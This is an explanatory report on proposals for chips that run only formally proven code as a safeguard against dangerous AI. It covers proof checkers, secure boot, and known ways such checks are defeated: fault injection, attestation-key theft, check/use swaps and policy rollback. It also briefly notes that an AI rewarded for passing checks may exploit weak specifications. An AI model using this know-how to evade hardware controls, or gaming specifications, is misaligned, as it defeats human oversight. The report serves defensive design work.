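# Tamper-proof hardware that executes only formally proven code

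## The proposal and what it requires of a chip

Tamper-proof hardware that executes only formally proven code is a proposed safeguard against dangerous artificial intelligence. The processor would require every program to come with a mathematical proof that it obeys certain rules. It would check the proof itself and run the program only if the proof is valid. It would also have to resist tampering by its owner, since the people it is meant to stop may have physical access to the chip.

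Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Steve Omohundro, of Beneficial AI Research, made the proposal in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023). They are worried about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or surpasses people at most tasks. Their main hardware claim is that a graphics processing unit (GPU), the type of chip that trains and runs most large AI models, can be built so that it "should be unable to run anything but" code that provably meets the GPU's specification. They compare running non-compliant code on such a chip to building a perpetual motion machine, which the laws of physics rule out. Because people could avoid the restriction by buying a different chip, they want the law to require every provider of sufficiently powerful hardware to build in the check.

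### Specifications, proofs and contracts

A formal specification states in a logical language what a system must or must not do, for instance that a program never writes outside its own region of memory. A formal proof is a list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier statements by a fixed rule. Since the rules are mechanical, a small program called a proof checker can check every step without interpreting the statements.

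Tegmark and Omohundro define three main terms. Proof-carrying code is software that comes with a proof that running it will satisfy a given specification. Provably compliant hardware is hardware that provably meets a specification. Their examples include a lock that opens only for the correct key and a GPU that won't run code without a proof. A provable contract is secure hardware that checks compliance with a specification before allowing an action. The contract may check proofs, cryptographic signatures or both, and a "meta-contract" controls who may create or change it, perhaps through a vote.

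The paper defines provably compliant hardware in two ways. Its summary table gives the definition above, while its running text defines it as hardware whose operation is governed by a provable contract. A GPU with a perfect proof checker attached to an unverified processor would arguably meet the text's definition but not the table's, which is stricter and is the one the safety argument depends on.

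Under the proposal, "AI is allowed to write the code and proof, but not the proof-checker." A proof can be extremely hard to find but is easy to check. The proposal's example is a checker for the formal language Metamath that takes only about 300 lines of Python. People would have to understand the specification and the checker, but not the program or the proof. They would not have to trust the AI that wrote them either, because the checker would reject a faulty or dishonest proof. The supply of proven programs has since grown. Tegmark (2025), in the talk *Provably Safe AI*, reported that AI systems given only a human-written specification produced code with a valid proof in 82% of attempts in the programming language Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean, though these figures concern the software and not the chip.

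Such a GPU would mostly not run neural networks, a position the authors themselves call controversial. They consider the inner workings of language models too messy to verify, and expect AI tools to translate what a network has learned into conventional software that people can prove things about. In *Provably Safe AI* (2023), a review posted on the forum LessWrong, Bayesian Investor objects that training a new network means running an unproven network on hardware that should refuse it. The review tentatively suggests proving that no information can leave the training run except through the process that tests the network for safety. That would preserve the rule, but the hardware would have to provide near-perfect isolation.

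### Where the idea came from

Proof-carrying code is much older than the worry about AGI. *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) describes a way for an operating system's kernel, the core part with access to everything, to run small programs from untrusted users at full speed. The kernel publishes a safety policy, the supplier attaches a proof that the program respects it, and the kernel checks the proof once, then runs the program with no further checks. Necula and Lee tested this on packet filters, short programs that pick out network traffic. Checking a proof took 1 to 3 milliseconds, and the filters ran faster than those made safe by the other methods they tested.

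A year later, Necula explained in *Proof-Carrying Code* why he preferred a proof to a cryptographic signature. A proof shows that the program itself is safe, while a signature shows who produced it, and even trusted people make mistakes and occasionally act maliciously. If someone alters the code or the proof in transit, the check will usually fail, and if it still succeeds, the altered program is also safe.

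In all this work, the check protected the host that ran it. The kernel's owner wanted the check to work and had no reason to sabotage the processor. Tegmark and Omohundro keep the mechanism, but their chip must enforce rules on whoever possesses it. Most of the hardware difficulties follow from that change.

Omohundro had approached the problem through infrastructure. His 2011 slides, *Design Principles for Safe AGI*, list properties he wanted to prove of early AI systems: a program runs only on specified hardware, uses only specified resources, and shuts down reliably in specified conditions. He also warned that proofs are only as good as the model of the machine they rely on, and that hardware at the time was not designed to be modelled accurately. He planned to start with limited, provably safe systems on ordinary computers and use them to design better hardware for later systems. In *The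 Safe-AI Scaffolding Strategy is a positive way forward* (2013), he likened this to the wooden form that holds up a stone arch during construction, and added that society's infrastructure must also detect and stop harmful systems that other people build. The journal article behind that post, *Autonomous Technology and the Greater Human Good* (2014), argued that existing computing infrastructure would be vulnerable to AI systems driven to protect themselves, acquire resources and replicate.

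The 2023 paper joined the two lines, and a larger group that included Tegmark and Omohundro soon placed it in a wider family of approaches. Their paper, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), describes AI systems with a quantitative safety guarantee, derived from a model of the world, a safety specification and a verifier. Its hardware examples are more modest than the GPU of 2023: AI hardware that provably works only in certain places (geofenced), only for a certain time, or only while a remote operator permits it. They think such partial successes may be feasible even if the most ambitious versions of the programme are not.

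That seems right for the specification, because "stop working after 31 December" is far easier to write in logic than "harm nobody". But the hardware requirements are little easier to meet. In the sketches that Tegmark and Omohundro give, the expiry date relies on a trustworthy clock inside the device, the geofence on a trustworthy satellite-positioning module, and the remote throttle on a steady supply of cryptographic tokens. A false time or position signal would defeat the first two even if the proof checker were left intact. In an example from Dalrymple and colleagues, a data centre must keep unauthorised programs off its machines, and the world model includes "cryptographically secured hardware". The proof therefore assumes that the hardware is secure, and somebody else has to make it so.

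### The vocabulary of hardware security

A threat model lists what an attacker can do, such as send programs over a network, open the case, or probe the chip with laboratory equipment. Every security guarantee is relative to a threat model. Omohundro accepts this in a later online comment, where he asks for designs that "adversaries in a specified class" provably cannot break. Even a valid proof of security against remote attackers may offer no protection against an attacker with a soldering iron.

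The trusted computing base is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold. A smaller base is better because there is less to get wrong. Necula counted only the simple proof-checking algorithm and the soundness of the safety policy. Leaving out the layers beneath the checker hardly matters for a host that already trusts its own computer, but the trusted base of a chip in an attacker's possession includes them. The 300 lines of Python look like a small base, but they depend on a Python interpreter, an operating system and a processor.

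Two cryptographic tools, hashes and digital signatures, recur throughout this report, though neither can establish that a program is safe. A hash is a short number, typically 256 bits long, that a fixed procedure computes from a file of any size. If the procedure is good, nobody can feasibly find two files with the same hash, so a chip can store a program's hash and later use it to confirm that the program has not changed. To create a digital signature, the signer applies a private key to a message, and anyone with the matching public key can then verify that the holder of the private key signed that message.

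Checks of this kind form a chain in which each piece of code checks the next. The chain starts with the root of trust, which is usually a small amount of fixed code and some keys inside the chip. Because the root of trust comes first, no earlier code can check it.

Physical protection comes in three kinds, which the phrase "tamper-proof" blurs together:

- Tamper-evident packaging shows afterwards that someone got in, as a broken seal does. It helps only if somebody inspects it.
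- Tamper-resistant packaging makes getting in slow, expensive or difficult.
- Tamper-responding packaging detects an intrusion and acts on it, normally by erasing the secret keys (zeroisation).

Tegmark and Omohundro rely mainly on the last kind. They concede that an attacker with enough energy can probably destroy any hardware, but they accept this because a destroyed chip can't run dangerous programs. They want to prevent an attacker from gaining control of a chip that still works. They also note the drawback that vandals can easily disable a device designed to disable itself under attack.

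### Six conditions

For a GPU to run only proven code in the sense the proposal needs, all of the following must be true.

1. The checker accepts only valid proofs. If a bug lets a false proof through, the rest of the chip will faithfully run an unsafe program.
2. The code that the chip checked is the code that it runs. An attacker who swaps the program after the check has bypassed the proof. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest saving time by having the operating system remember which proofs it has already checked, which is sensible, but it makes that record worth attacking.
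3. The processor's design is correct. A proof about a program is a proof about what its instructions do on an idealised machine. Necula and Lee deliberately left the pipeline, cache, timing and interrupts of the real processor out of theirs, as irrelevant to their task. If the real design departs from the idealised one in a way that matters, the theorem remains true and the program may still misbehave.
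4. The manufactured silicon matches the design. A factory, or someone inside it, could add a circuit that appears in no blueprint.
5. The chip's secrets and internal state survive observation and interference. An attacker may read keys from unintended signals such as power use, or disturb the chip at the moment when it decides whether to accept a program. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have already hacked formally verified systems through the physical properties of the hardware.
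6. A distant party can tell that all this is so. A regulator or a treaty partner needs evidence that a genuine chip with the right rules is at the other end of the line, and not a software imitation. The usual evidence is attestation, a signed statement by the chip about its identity and the software it has loaded.

The guarantee fails if any one of these six conditions fails. If each held with an independent probability of 0.99, a figure chosen only for illustration, all six would hold with probability 0.99⁶, or about 0.94. Redundancy, by contrast, improves reliability. As Dalrymple and colleagues point out, if two redundant components each fail at a rate of at most 1/*n*, and fail independently, both fail together at a rate of at most 1/*n*².

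Even that figure is too optimistic, because it treats failures as accidents, whereas an attacker looks for the weakest part and concentrates on it. If someone extracts the private key that a single chip uses for attestation, an ordinary computer holding that key can sign statements as though it were the genuine chip, and a distant regulator will accept them. This works even if the proof checker, processor and factory are flawless, because the attacker's programs run on the ordinary computer.

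Failures differ in how far they spread. A mistake in the checker or the processor design is present in every copy of the chip, so anyone who finds it can exploit it on all of them, possibly remotely. Someone attacking the hardware physically may have to repeat the attack on each device, unless the first one yields a secret that many devices share. This difference could matter a good deal for a rule about very large AI systems, which need thousands of chips.

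A chip could also meet all six conditions and enforce a useless rule. Several readers in the LessWrong discussion thought this was the proposal's real weakness, since nobody knows how to state "do not help terrorists spread a virus" as a property of a program's inputs and outputs. Omohundro replied that coarse rules, such as a ban on out-of-bounds memory access or on exposing private information, would help a lot, and that he believed coarse constraints would be enough to prevent existentially bad outcomes. Another reader asked what would stop someone from proving compliance with a different specification, under which a plane flies into any building its owner chooses. The paper's answer is the meta-contract, which means the chip must protect the specification it enforces, and the keys that authorise changes to it, as carefully as it protects the checker.

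Tegmark and Omohundro do not claim to have met these conditions. Their paper ends with a list of challenge problems for other researchers, including a rigorous theory of provably compliant hardware and a proof that a device would detect every physically possible attack.

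## How a chip can check a proof before it runs a program

A chip that runs only proven code needs a proof checker that never accepts a false proof. This is the best-understood part of the proposal, because programmers have been building such checkers since the 1990s. They have found that the checker can be very small, but that the statements being proved can take more lines than the checker and are easy to get wrong.

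### From a program to a formula

In Necula and Lee's 1996 system, the host's safety policy has three parts. A precondition lists what the host guarantees when it starts the program, such as which memory addresses the program may use. A set of axioms and rules defines what counts as a proof. A verification-condition generator reads the program and produces a logical formula. If the formula is true, the program never breaks the policy.

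The supplier runs the generator on the program to produce the formula that must be proved, then sends the program with a proof attached. The host runs the generator again on the code it received and checks that the proof establishes the resulting formula. If the host didn't regenerate the formula, a supplier could attach a harmless program's proof to a harmful program.

Necula and Lee define safety using an imaginary machine that works like the real processor, a DEC Alpha, except that it performs a check before every memory access and halts if the check fails. A program is safe if it never fails a check on this machine. Once someone has proved that a program is safe, the checks are unnecessary, so it can run at full speed on the real processor, which doesn't perform them.

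### A worked example

For example, a program might fill an array with zeros. The array starts at address a and has n cells, numbered 0 to n − 1.

```
1   i := 0
2   if i ≥ n, go to 6
3   memory[a + i] := 0
4   i := i + 1
5   go to 2
6   return
```

The predicate wr(x) means that the program may write to address x. The host's precondition is that n ≥ 0 and that wr(a + k) holds for every k with 0 ≤ k < n. The program must never write anywhere else.

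The generator works backwards. For each instruction it computes what must be true just before that instruction for nothing to go wrong afterwards. A loop gives it no fixed end to start from, so the supplier also provides an invariant, a statement that is true every time the program reaches the top of the loop. Here the invariant is 0 ≤ i ≤ n. The generator then proceeds as follows:

- Line 5 returns to the top of the loop, so the invariant must hold before it: 0 ≤ i ≤ n.
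- Line 4 adds 1 to i, so before it the same must hold of i + 1: 0 ≤ i + 1 ≤ n.
- Line 3 writes to memory, which adds the bounds condition: wr(a + i), and 0 ≤ i + 1 ≤ n.
- Line 2 lets the program into the loop body only if i < n, so the condition for line 3 has to hold only in that case.

The resulting formula has two clauses. Given the precondition, they must hold for all values of a, n and i and for all contents of memory:

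1. 0 ≤ 0 ≤ n.
2. If 0 ≤ i ≤ n and i < n, then wr(a + i) and 0 ≤ i + 1 ≤ n.

Clause 1 means that the invariant holds when the program first reaches the loop, which follows from n ≥ 0. Clause 2 means that each pass is safe and leaves the invariant true for the next one. Since 0 ≤ i < n, the precondition gives wr(a + i). Since i < n and both are whole numbers, i + 1 ≤ n. These steps complete the proof, although a machine-checkable version would spell out every use of a rule.

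Suppose someone changes line 2 to "if i > n, go to 6", a common programming mistake. The generator then produces a different clause 2, which assumes i ≤ n instead of i < n. The old proof relied on i < n at both steps, so it no longer proves the formula and the checker rejects it. No other proof exists, because the new clause is false. When i = n, the program writes one cell past the end of the array.

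If line 1 sets i to 1, the program is still safe, because it only leaves cell 0 unchanged. But the old proof fails, because its invariant is false for an empty array when the loop begins. The supplier has to send a new proof with the weaker invariant 0 ≤ i. A rejected program may therefore still be safe. If line 3 writes 7 instead of 0, the program does something different, but the formula doesn't change and the old proof still passes, because the policy doesn't restrict which values the program writes.

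The example also treats i as an ordinary whole number. Registers on the Alpha hold 64 bits and wrap round to zero when they overflow, so Necula and Lee had to define addition as (x + y) mod 2⁶⁴ and prove facts about that operation. Even the proof that adding 8 and then subtracting 8 leaves a number unchanged needs the premise that the original number fits in a register.

### What the 1996 experiments measured

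Necula and Lee wrote four packet filters. The simplest had 8 instructions, came to 385 bytes with its proof, and took 0.78 milliseconds to check. The longest had 47 instructions, came to 1,024 bytes, and took 2.35 milliseconds to check. Proofs were about three times the size of the code. Checking needed at most 25 kilobytes of working memory plus 4 for the stack, which a very modest processor inside a larger chip could supply.

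Checking a proof delays a program's start but lets it run faster afterward. For the packet filter studied in most detail, proof-carrying code overtook the standard interpreted filter after 1,200 packets, or a little over a second of traffic on the test network. It took 28,000 packets to overtake the closest competitor, a method that inserts run-time checks into the code. A GPU program that runs for weeks would make up the time spent on a far slower check.

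Those filters contained no loops. The one program with a loop that they report, a 39-instruction checksum routine, took 3.6 milliseconds to check and ran twice as fast as the standard C version. They had to write its invariants by hand, and call this the main obstacle to generating proofs automatically for general programs.

### Shrinking the part that people must trust

A proof checker cannot ensure safety if the formula being proved is wrong. *Foundational Proof-Carrying Code* (Appel, 2001) reports that the program generating this formula ran to 23,000 lines of C in the version of proof-carrying code that the company Cedilla Systems later built. A mistake in the generator could lead the supplier to prove, and the host to accept, a formula that does not imply safety. Appel thought that proving the generator correct by machine would be daunting.

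He removed the generator instead. His approach describes the processor directly in logic, as a relation between one state of the machine (its registers and memory) and the next. An instruction that would break the policy has no next state. A program is safe if, wherever the host loads it, every state it can reach has a next state. For a program consisting of the numbers 8420, 2837, 2938 and 2384, the theorem is safe(8420; 2837; 2938; 2384), and the proof must derive it from basic logic and arithmetic. The supplier must now prove, as lemmas, the rules about loops and data types that were built into the generator.

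In *A Trustworthy Proof Checker*, Appel, Michael and colleagues (2003) set out to learn how small the trusted part could be, and got it down to 2,668 lines. The checker itself is 803 lines of C, more than half of which are a parser that reads the axioms and definitions. The other 1,865 lines specify the logic, the arithmetic, the instructions of the Sparc processor and the safety policy. People have to read and believe these as well, because "an accurate checker does no good if it checks the wrong theorem".

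| System | Lines to trust | What the count covers |
|---|---|---|
| Metamath checker in Python | about 300 | Proof checking, with no description of any processor |
| Checker by Appel and colleagues | 2,668 | Proof checking, logic, Sparc instructions and safety policy |
| SpecialJ, a Java system using proof-carrying code | 36,000 | The whole trusted part of the system |
| Other Java virtual machines | 50,000 to 200,000 | The whole trusted part of the system |

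The Metamath figure that Tegmark and Omohundro cite leaves out the formal description that a chip would need of its own instructions. That description turned out to be the largest item. A GPU's would probably be longer than the Sparc's, because Appel's 2001 description left out floating-point arithmetic, which is what a GPU mainly does.

The smaller count matters because longer code tends to contain more bugs, and an attacker needs only one. Appel and colleagues cite an earlier investigation that found about one security-relevant bug per 3,000 lines in early Java-enabled browsers. At that rate, 36,000 lines would contain about twelve such bugs and 2,668 lines about one. This is only a rough guide, since they were trying much harder than browser makers to write simple code.

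Appel and colleagues point out that proving the checker itself correct would enlarge the trusted part, because another program would have to check that proof, relative to another set of axioms. They recommend other ways of gaining confidence, such as running each proof through independently written checkers. Another is to read the checker's compiled form, about 3,900 Sparc instructions, in case the compiler has introduced an error or a deliberate back door. That seems a small amount of work for a checker that a factory fixes permanently in silicon.

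The test proof was 287,285 lines long when written out in full, and the checker took 9.4 seconds to verify it on a 1 GHz desktop computer of the period. The proof's internal representation had 4.2 million nodes of up to three numbers each, which would take roughly 50 megabytes at four bytes per number. The smaller trusted base therefore requires a larger proof, and a chip using this approach would need much more protected memory than the 1996 checker used.

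The remedy was to check in two stages. The host first checks, just once, a long proof that a set of typing rules is sound for the processor. Each program then needs only a short derivation using those rules. Appel and colleagues report that this adds 366 lines to the checker. *Interfacing Compilers, Proof Checkers, and Proofs for Foundational Proof-Carrying Code* (Wu, 2005) describes the first complete system of this kind, from compiler to checker, with a "nearly complete" machine-checkable proof that the rules are sound.

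Princeton University's *Foundational Proof-Carrying Code*, a history of the project, dates the work from 1999 to 2005 and lists eight doctoral theses from it. The work established that certain compiled programs access only their own memory. This property is valuable, but it is about the simplest that a safety policy for AI could contain.

### Why checking is cheap and finding a proof is hard

Each step of a formal proof lists a rule and the earlier steps to which the rule applies. The checker looks up those steps, substitutes symbols according to the rule, and compares the result with the statement recorded for that step. It never has to choose between alternatives, so the Metamath checker's running time grows in proportion to the length of the proof.

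Searching for a proof means making a choice at every step, so if the proof is a string of n binary symbols, there are 2ⁿ candidates. Tegmark and Omohundro note that breaking a problem into parts makes the search much smaller. Finding two separate proofs of length n requires a search through 2ⁿ + 2ⁿ candidates, while finding a single proof of length 2n requires a search through 2²ⁿ. With n = 20, that is about two million candidates against about a trillion. This depends on finding a good place to break the problem, which they expect language models to help with.

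They also argue that a proof must exist for every true safety property, because a computer has only finitely many states. Necula and Lee call the general problem undecidable, meaning that no procedure can settle every case. The two positions are compatible, because Necula and Lee are discussing the general logical problem and not a machine of fixed size. But a GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory has about 2 to the power of 640 billion possible memory states, so a proof that went through them one by one could never be written down. Some safe programs may have no proof short enough for anyone to find or for the chip to read.

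If it is too hard to prove that i stays below n, the supplier can insert a test immediately before the write to stop the program whenever i ≥ n. The bounds condition is then trivial to prove, but the program must run an extra instruction on every pass. Necula and Lee mention this option, although their filters never needed it. It works whenever the chip can test the property with little computation while the program runs. The chip can test array bounds this way, but not whether a plan is harmless.

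### Checkers in everyday use

Necula and Lee's filters ran faster than interpreted filters written in a language called the Berkeley Packet Filter. Its descendant, eBPF, now lets administrators load small programs into the Linux kernel for networking, monitoring and security. Before a program runs, a part of the kernel called the verifier examines every path through it. The verifier works out what range of values each register can hold at each point, without a proof from the supplier, and rejects the program if a memory access might fall outside its bounds.

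This arrangement puts the hard part of the work in the trusted part of the system. As a result, the verifier rejects many safe programs because its estimates are too coarse, and it is complicated enough to contain mistakes. In 2020 the security researcher Manfred Paul found that it miscalculated the range of values a register could hold after certain 32-bit operations. A program that the verifier accepted as staying within bounds could therefore read and write kernel memory, and Paul used the error at a hacking contest to gain full control of a Linux machine from an ordinary user account. Researchers have since found more errors by building tools that compare the verifier's range calculations with what the instructions do.

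The patch proposal *Introduce proof-based verifier enhancement* (Sun, 2025) would bring proof-carrying code back into the kernel. When the verifier cannot continue, it outputs the exact condition that would let it do so and sends this to an ordinary program outside the kernel. That program calls an automated solver to prove the condition. The solver has more than 500,000 lines of code, but nobody has to trust it, because the kernel checks its proof with about 5,000 lines of its own.

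Sun describes a nine-instruction program in which a number can only be 0 or −134. One path is taken only if the number is −136, so it can never run. The verifier's ranges are too imprecise to show this, so the verifier rejects the program for an error on that path. The solver's proof that the path is impossible has 715 steps and takes up about 17 kilobytes. In a test on 512 programs that the verifier had rejected, the new method got 403 accepted. The largest proof was 8.4 megabytes and took about three seconds to check.

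These are good figures for a proof checker inside a working operating system. However, the kernel still computes the condition the solver must prove, so a mistake there would have the same effect as one in Necula's generator. The existing verifier also remains in place and trusted. eBPF programs call kernel helper functions that the verifier does not examine, so even a perfect verifier would leave a good deal of unproven code in use.

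WebAssembly, a low-level program format that all major browsers can run, restricts the structure of programs so that a validator can check their types in a single pass, without searching for anything. Every instruction has a type that specifies what values it takes and what values it leaves behind, and jumps can go only to the boundaries of marked blocks. The runtime checks memory bounds during execution and stops the program if it tries to access anything outside its own memory.

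WebAssembly's design is regular enough for mathematicians to prove theorems about it. In 2018 Conrad Watt published a machine-checked proof that its type system is sound, and the work exposed several errors in the official specification, which its maintainers then corrected. However, the validator checks WebAssembly while the processor runs machine code, so people also have to trust the compiler that translates one into the other. In 2023 the developers of Wasmtime, a widely used WebAssembly runtime, fixed a compiler bug that miscalculated some memory addresses and could let a valid program reach outside its sandbox. Proof-carrying code avoids this problem because its proofs are about the machine code itself.

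A chip designer could borrow from both WebAssembly, whose restricted format makes checking simple, and Sun's proposal, which shows that a small checker can use a huge, untrusted solver. But neither has to withstand an owner who controls the machine around it, and neither checks much more than whether a program keeps to its own memory and avoids crashing the host.

### A proof covers only the stated property

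The checker establishes only the property in the policy, so it accepts the array program that writes 7 where it should write 0. Programs that pass the eBPF verifier have likewise leaked kernel addresses to software outside the kernel in the records they send out, because the verifier checks whether a program may read and write certain memory, not whether the contents should be secret.

For AI, the most important case is a neural network's weights, the billions of numbers that it acquires in training and that determine what it does. The program that runs a network is short: it loads the weights, multiplies them by the input, applies some simple functions and repeats. A supplier could prove that such a program uses only its own memory, always finishes and multiplies correctly. But the chip treats the weights as data, not as part of the program. The formula in Necula and Lee's system begins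 "for all contents of memory", so a single proof covers every possible set of weights, including those of a model that designs pathogens. The chip would find the proof valid and run that model, although nothing had been proven about its weights in particular.

The same is true of any interpreter. A fully proven Python interpreter would run any Python program, and the chip would treat that program as data.

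One response is to let the chip run only weights whose hash or signature appears on an approved list. This may well be useful, but it replaces proof with somebody's approval. Another is to require a stronger theorem, that outputs always satisfy some property P whatever is in memory. The general-purpose inference program would then fail the check, because some weights would produce outputs that violate P. A supplier could pass only by fixing the weights and proving P for that particular network, which nobody knows how to do for large networks and interesting properties.

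Tegmark and Omohundro accept this consequence, so they expect their GPU to run mostly conventional software. They describe two ways to obtain such software. A language model could write the program directly, much as a scientist explains a phenomenon first grasped by intuition. Alternatively, a second AI system could examine the inside of the trained network and translate what it finds into code, which is a task for mechanistic interpretability. They warn that the first method may come too late, because a system able to put all its own knowledge into code may already have to be an AGI.

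They do not expect the translated program to be slower. They think a network is powerful because it learns easily, through small adjustments to its weights, and not because of how it computes afterwards. Once it has found a good algorithm, ordinary code could run that algorithm just as well.

This is plausible for skills that have a compact algorithm, such as sorting or arithmetic. It is much less obvious for translation or conversation, where most of what a network has learned may be millions of small facts and associations. A faithful program for those might consist of a little logic and an enormous table of learned numbers, and the table would raise the same problem as the weights. Somebody would also have to define a correct translation or a harmless conversation before anyone could prove that the program produces one.

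Researchers have made only modest progress so far in translating neural networks into ordinary code. In 2024 a group that included Tegmark automatically turned small recurrent networks into short Python programs for tasks such as adding binary numbers. This shows that the translation is possible in principle, even without a language model's help. But people already knew algorithms for those tasks, and the networks were far smaller than a language model with hundreds of billions of weights. A GPU that enforced this rule today could not run any of the AI systems that people buy GPUs for.

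### Proofs written by AI

AI systems have become much better at writing proofs about conventional programs. In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro had to rely on results from pure mathematics, citing an OpenAI system that proved 56.5% of a set of Metamath theorems in 2020 and a Meta system that proved 82.6% in 2022. People had already built whole verified operating systems, the best known being seL4, but only with what Tegmark and Omohundro call gargantuan effort. Tegmark has since reported 2025 results in which AI systems wrote both the program and the proof, which suggests that the effort is falling quickly, at least for problems of benchmark size.

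The success rate in that work was about three times as high in Dafny as in Lean. Much of the difference is probably because Dafny passes most of the reasoning to an automatic solver and needs only hints from the programmer, such as loop invariants, while a Lean proof normally has to spell out more of the argument. Lean's approach has an advantage for a chip because it produces an explicit proof that a small checker can verify. A chip that accepted Dafny's result directly would also have to rely on the solver being correct, unless the solver produced a proof, as the one in Sun's proposal does.

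A low success rate is less of a problem here, since a failed attempt uses only computing time. But a weak specification can let a useless program pass. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order, a program that ignores its input and returns an empty list satisfies it, and has a very short proof. The specification must also require that the output contain exactly the items of the input. Developers who reward an AI system for passing the check also reward it for exploiting such gaps, whether or not it understands that doing so is wrong.

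Assumptions can also leave gaps. If the precondition in the array example contained a contradiction, such as n ≥ 0 and n < 0, the formula would be true of every program, because anything follows from a contradiction. Appel and colleagues show that an extra axiom can have the same effect. In their notation, a single line can declare a constant called "invalid" that counts as a proof of every statement. Languages for verified programming contain similar features because programmers often want to assume a lemma now and prove it later. Lean has a keyword for this, and Dafny has statements that assume a fact without proof. A benchmark has to exclude these features to avoid recording meaningless successes, and a chip has to reject proofs that use them because otherwise it would run any program.

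The chip can keep a supplier from tampering with the theorem by storing the axioms, the processor description and the policy itself, and accepting only the program, the invariants and the proof from outside. This does not help if the policy is wrong. Policy writers have less protection from their mistakes than programmers usually do, because a program that meets a faulty specification still passes every check. Tegmark and Omohundro want people to write the specifications with the help of AI, "to ensure that all desirable properties are fully specified". An AI reviewer could look for trivial programs that satisfy a draft, like the sorting program that returns nothing. It could not prove that the draft captures what people meant, because nobody has written that down in logic for the checker to compare with the draft.

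## How chips refuse unsigned code, and how induced faults defeat the check

Many phones, games consoles and servers check a program's signature before starting it, a procedure called secure boot. Commercial processors do not require a proof, but a chip that ran only proven code would need something very like secure boot, because the proof checker is itself a program that has to start up intact. Console makers have used signature checks for more than twenty years to stop their own customers from running unsigned code, so there is a long record of how these checks hold up when the attacker owns the device.

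### Secure boot step by step

AMD's server chips contain a small separate processor, the AMD Secure Processor, which starts first and handles the security of the rest. Buhren and Krachenfels (2021), in *One Glitch to Rule Them All*, describe how it starts:

1. It runs code from read-only memory (ROM), which the factory fixed in the silicon and nobody can update.
2. This code reads a public key from an ordinary flash memory chip on the circuit board, computes the key's hash and compares it with a hash stored in the ROM. If the two differ, start-up ends there.
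3. It reads a small operating system from the same flash memory and uses the key to verify the signature on it.
4. That operating system loads the next piece of firmware (the low-level software that runs a device) and verifies its signature too.

Anyone with a $12 programming tool can rewrite the flash memory, but that should not let them run their own software. A substituted public key would not match the hash stored in the chip, and software signed with the wrong private key fails step 3. Only the ROM code and that one short hash need protection inside the chip.

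Many designs keep the hash in one-time-programmable memory, often called fuses, which a manufacturer can write only once. The same chip can then serve many customers, each with its own key. Raspberry Pi uses this arrangement in the RP2350, a microcontroller (a small, self-contained computer chip) that costs about a dollar.

A signature stays valid after someone finds a bug in the signed program, so an attacker could install an old, faulty version. Rollback protection prevents this. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) defines it as a rule that the chip runs only firmware whose version number is greater than a value held in secure memory. A proof-checking chip would need the same protection for its safety policy. Otherwise its owner could restore an early policy with a known gap and supply a valid proof that a harmful program satisfies it.

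### A signature shows approval, a proof shows behaviour

AMD's system shows how little a signature reveals about the code. So that remote customers could require up-to-date firmware, AMD derived some of the chip's keys from firmware version numbers. But the version number is just a field in the file's header, and only the signature connects it to what the firmware does. After Buhren and Krachenfels bypassed the signature check, they labelled their own program version 255, the highest possible, and the chip derived the corresponding secrets for it. They recommend using a hash of the firmware instead, which would tie the keys to the exact code.

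A proof covers behaviour, as Necula argued, but a chip can verify a signature quickly and with very little memory. Signatures also work for any file, including a neural network's weights.

In a hybrid design, a regulator or testing laboratory could run the proof checker on its own computer and, if the proof is valid, sign the program's hash together with the name of the policy. The chip would then check only the signature. Java smart cards have long worked roughly this way because many are too small to run the full type check on a new program, so the issuer runs it elsewhere and signs the result.

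The hybrid greatly enlarges the trusted computing base, which now includes the laboratory's computer, the staff who can use the signing key, and whatever protects that key from theft. A thief who copied the key could approve any program for every chip that accepts that key. The laboratory could remove some of this need for trust by publishing each program and proof so that outsiders can repeat the check, and the chip could require signatures from two laboratories that use different checkers.

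The hybrid is safer than a checker in ROM in one respect. If someone finds an error in the laboratory's checker, the laboratory can correct it, recheck the old proofs and withdraw any bad approvals through rollback protection. An error in a ROM checker lasts as long as the chip. The hybrid therefore seems the more sensible choice for a first generation of such hardware.

### Between the check and the use

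Either kind of check is useless if the chip then runs code other than what it checked. If a chip reads a program from external memory once to check it and again to run it, an attacker who controls the memory can supply a genuine program for the first reading and a different one for the second. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw.

The usual remedy is to copy the program into memory inside the chip, check that copy and then run it. This works for start-up code, which takes up only kilobytes. But the weights and data of a large AI model occupy many gigabytes of external memory, so the chip would also have to verify each block as it arrives.

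An attacker can defeat the check even when the chip first copies the firmware into its own memory. In a hacking competition that Raspberry Pi launched in 2024, the independent researcher Kévin Courdesses attacked the RP2350 just after it had copied new firmware into its memory and just before it computed the hash. According to Raspberry Pi's *Security through transparency*, a single precisely timed laser pulse made the chip compute the hash over other data he had chosen. If that data was a validly signed program, the cryptography worked correctly and the check passed, but the chip then ran the unsigned firmware it had copied.

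A program that can alter its own instructions, or the checker's memory, can also turn into unchecked code while it runs. Processors normally prevent this with a memory protection unit, a circuit that controls which regions of memory a program may read, write or execute. The start-up code has to switch this circuit on, so an attacker can try to disrupt that step too.

### Mistakes that nobody can correct

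The simplest way to get past secure boot is to exploit an ordinary bug in the ROM. In September 2019 a researcher known as axi0mX published checkm8, an attack on the start-up code of Apple's A5 to A11 chips, which are used in the iPhone 4S to the iPhone X. Writing for the CERT Coordination Center, which catalogues software vulnerabilities, Hatleback, Dormann and Manion attribute the flaw to a use-after-free error, in which a program keeps using memory it has already released. An attacker with physical access to the phone can run any code on it, and the only complete remedy CERT could offer was to replace the device.

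A second such attack, usbliter8, followed in June 2026 and affects the A12 and A13 chips. The Hacker News (2026) reports that it requires physical possession of the device and a special circuit board, and that it finishes in under two seconds, before any of Apple's signed software loads. TechSpot notes that the two attacks together cover every iPhone from the 4S to the 11, and the iPhone 11 can still run recent versions of Apple's software.

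A proof of memory safety that covered released memory would have ruled out the checkm8 error before Apple made the first chip. The usbliter8 flaw lies in the USB controller, which writes incoming data directly into memory. Infosecurity Magazine's *Unpatchable BootROM Flaw Impacts Apple A12, A13 Chips* explains that undersized packets can move the controller's write position backwards, so that it overwrites memory the start-up code is using. A proof about the start-up code alone would have missed this flaw, because it would have assumed that the controller writes only where it should.

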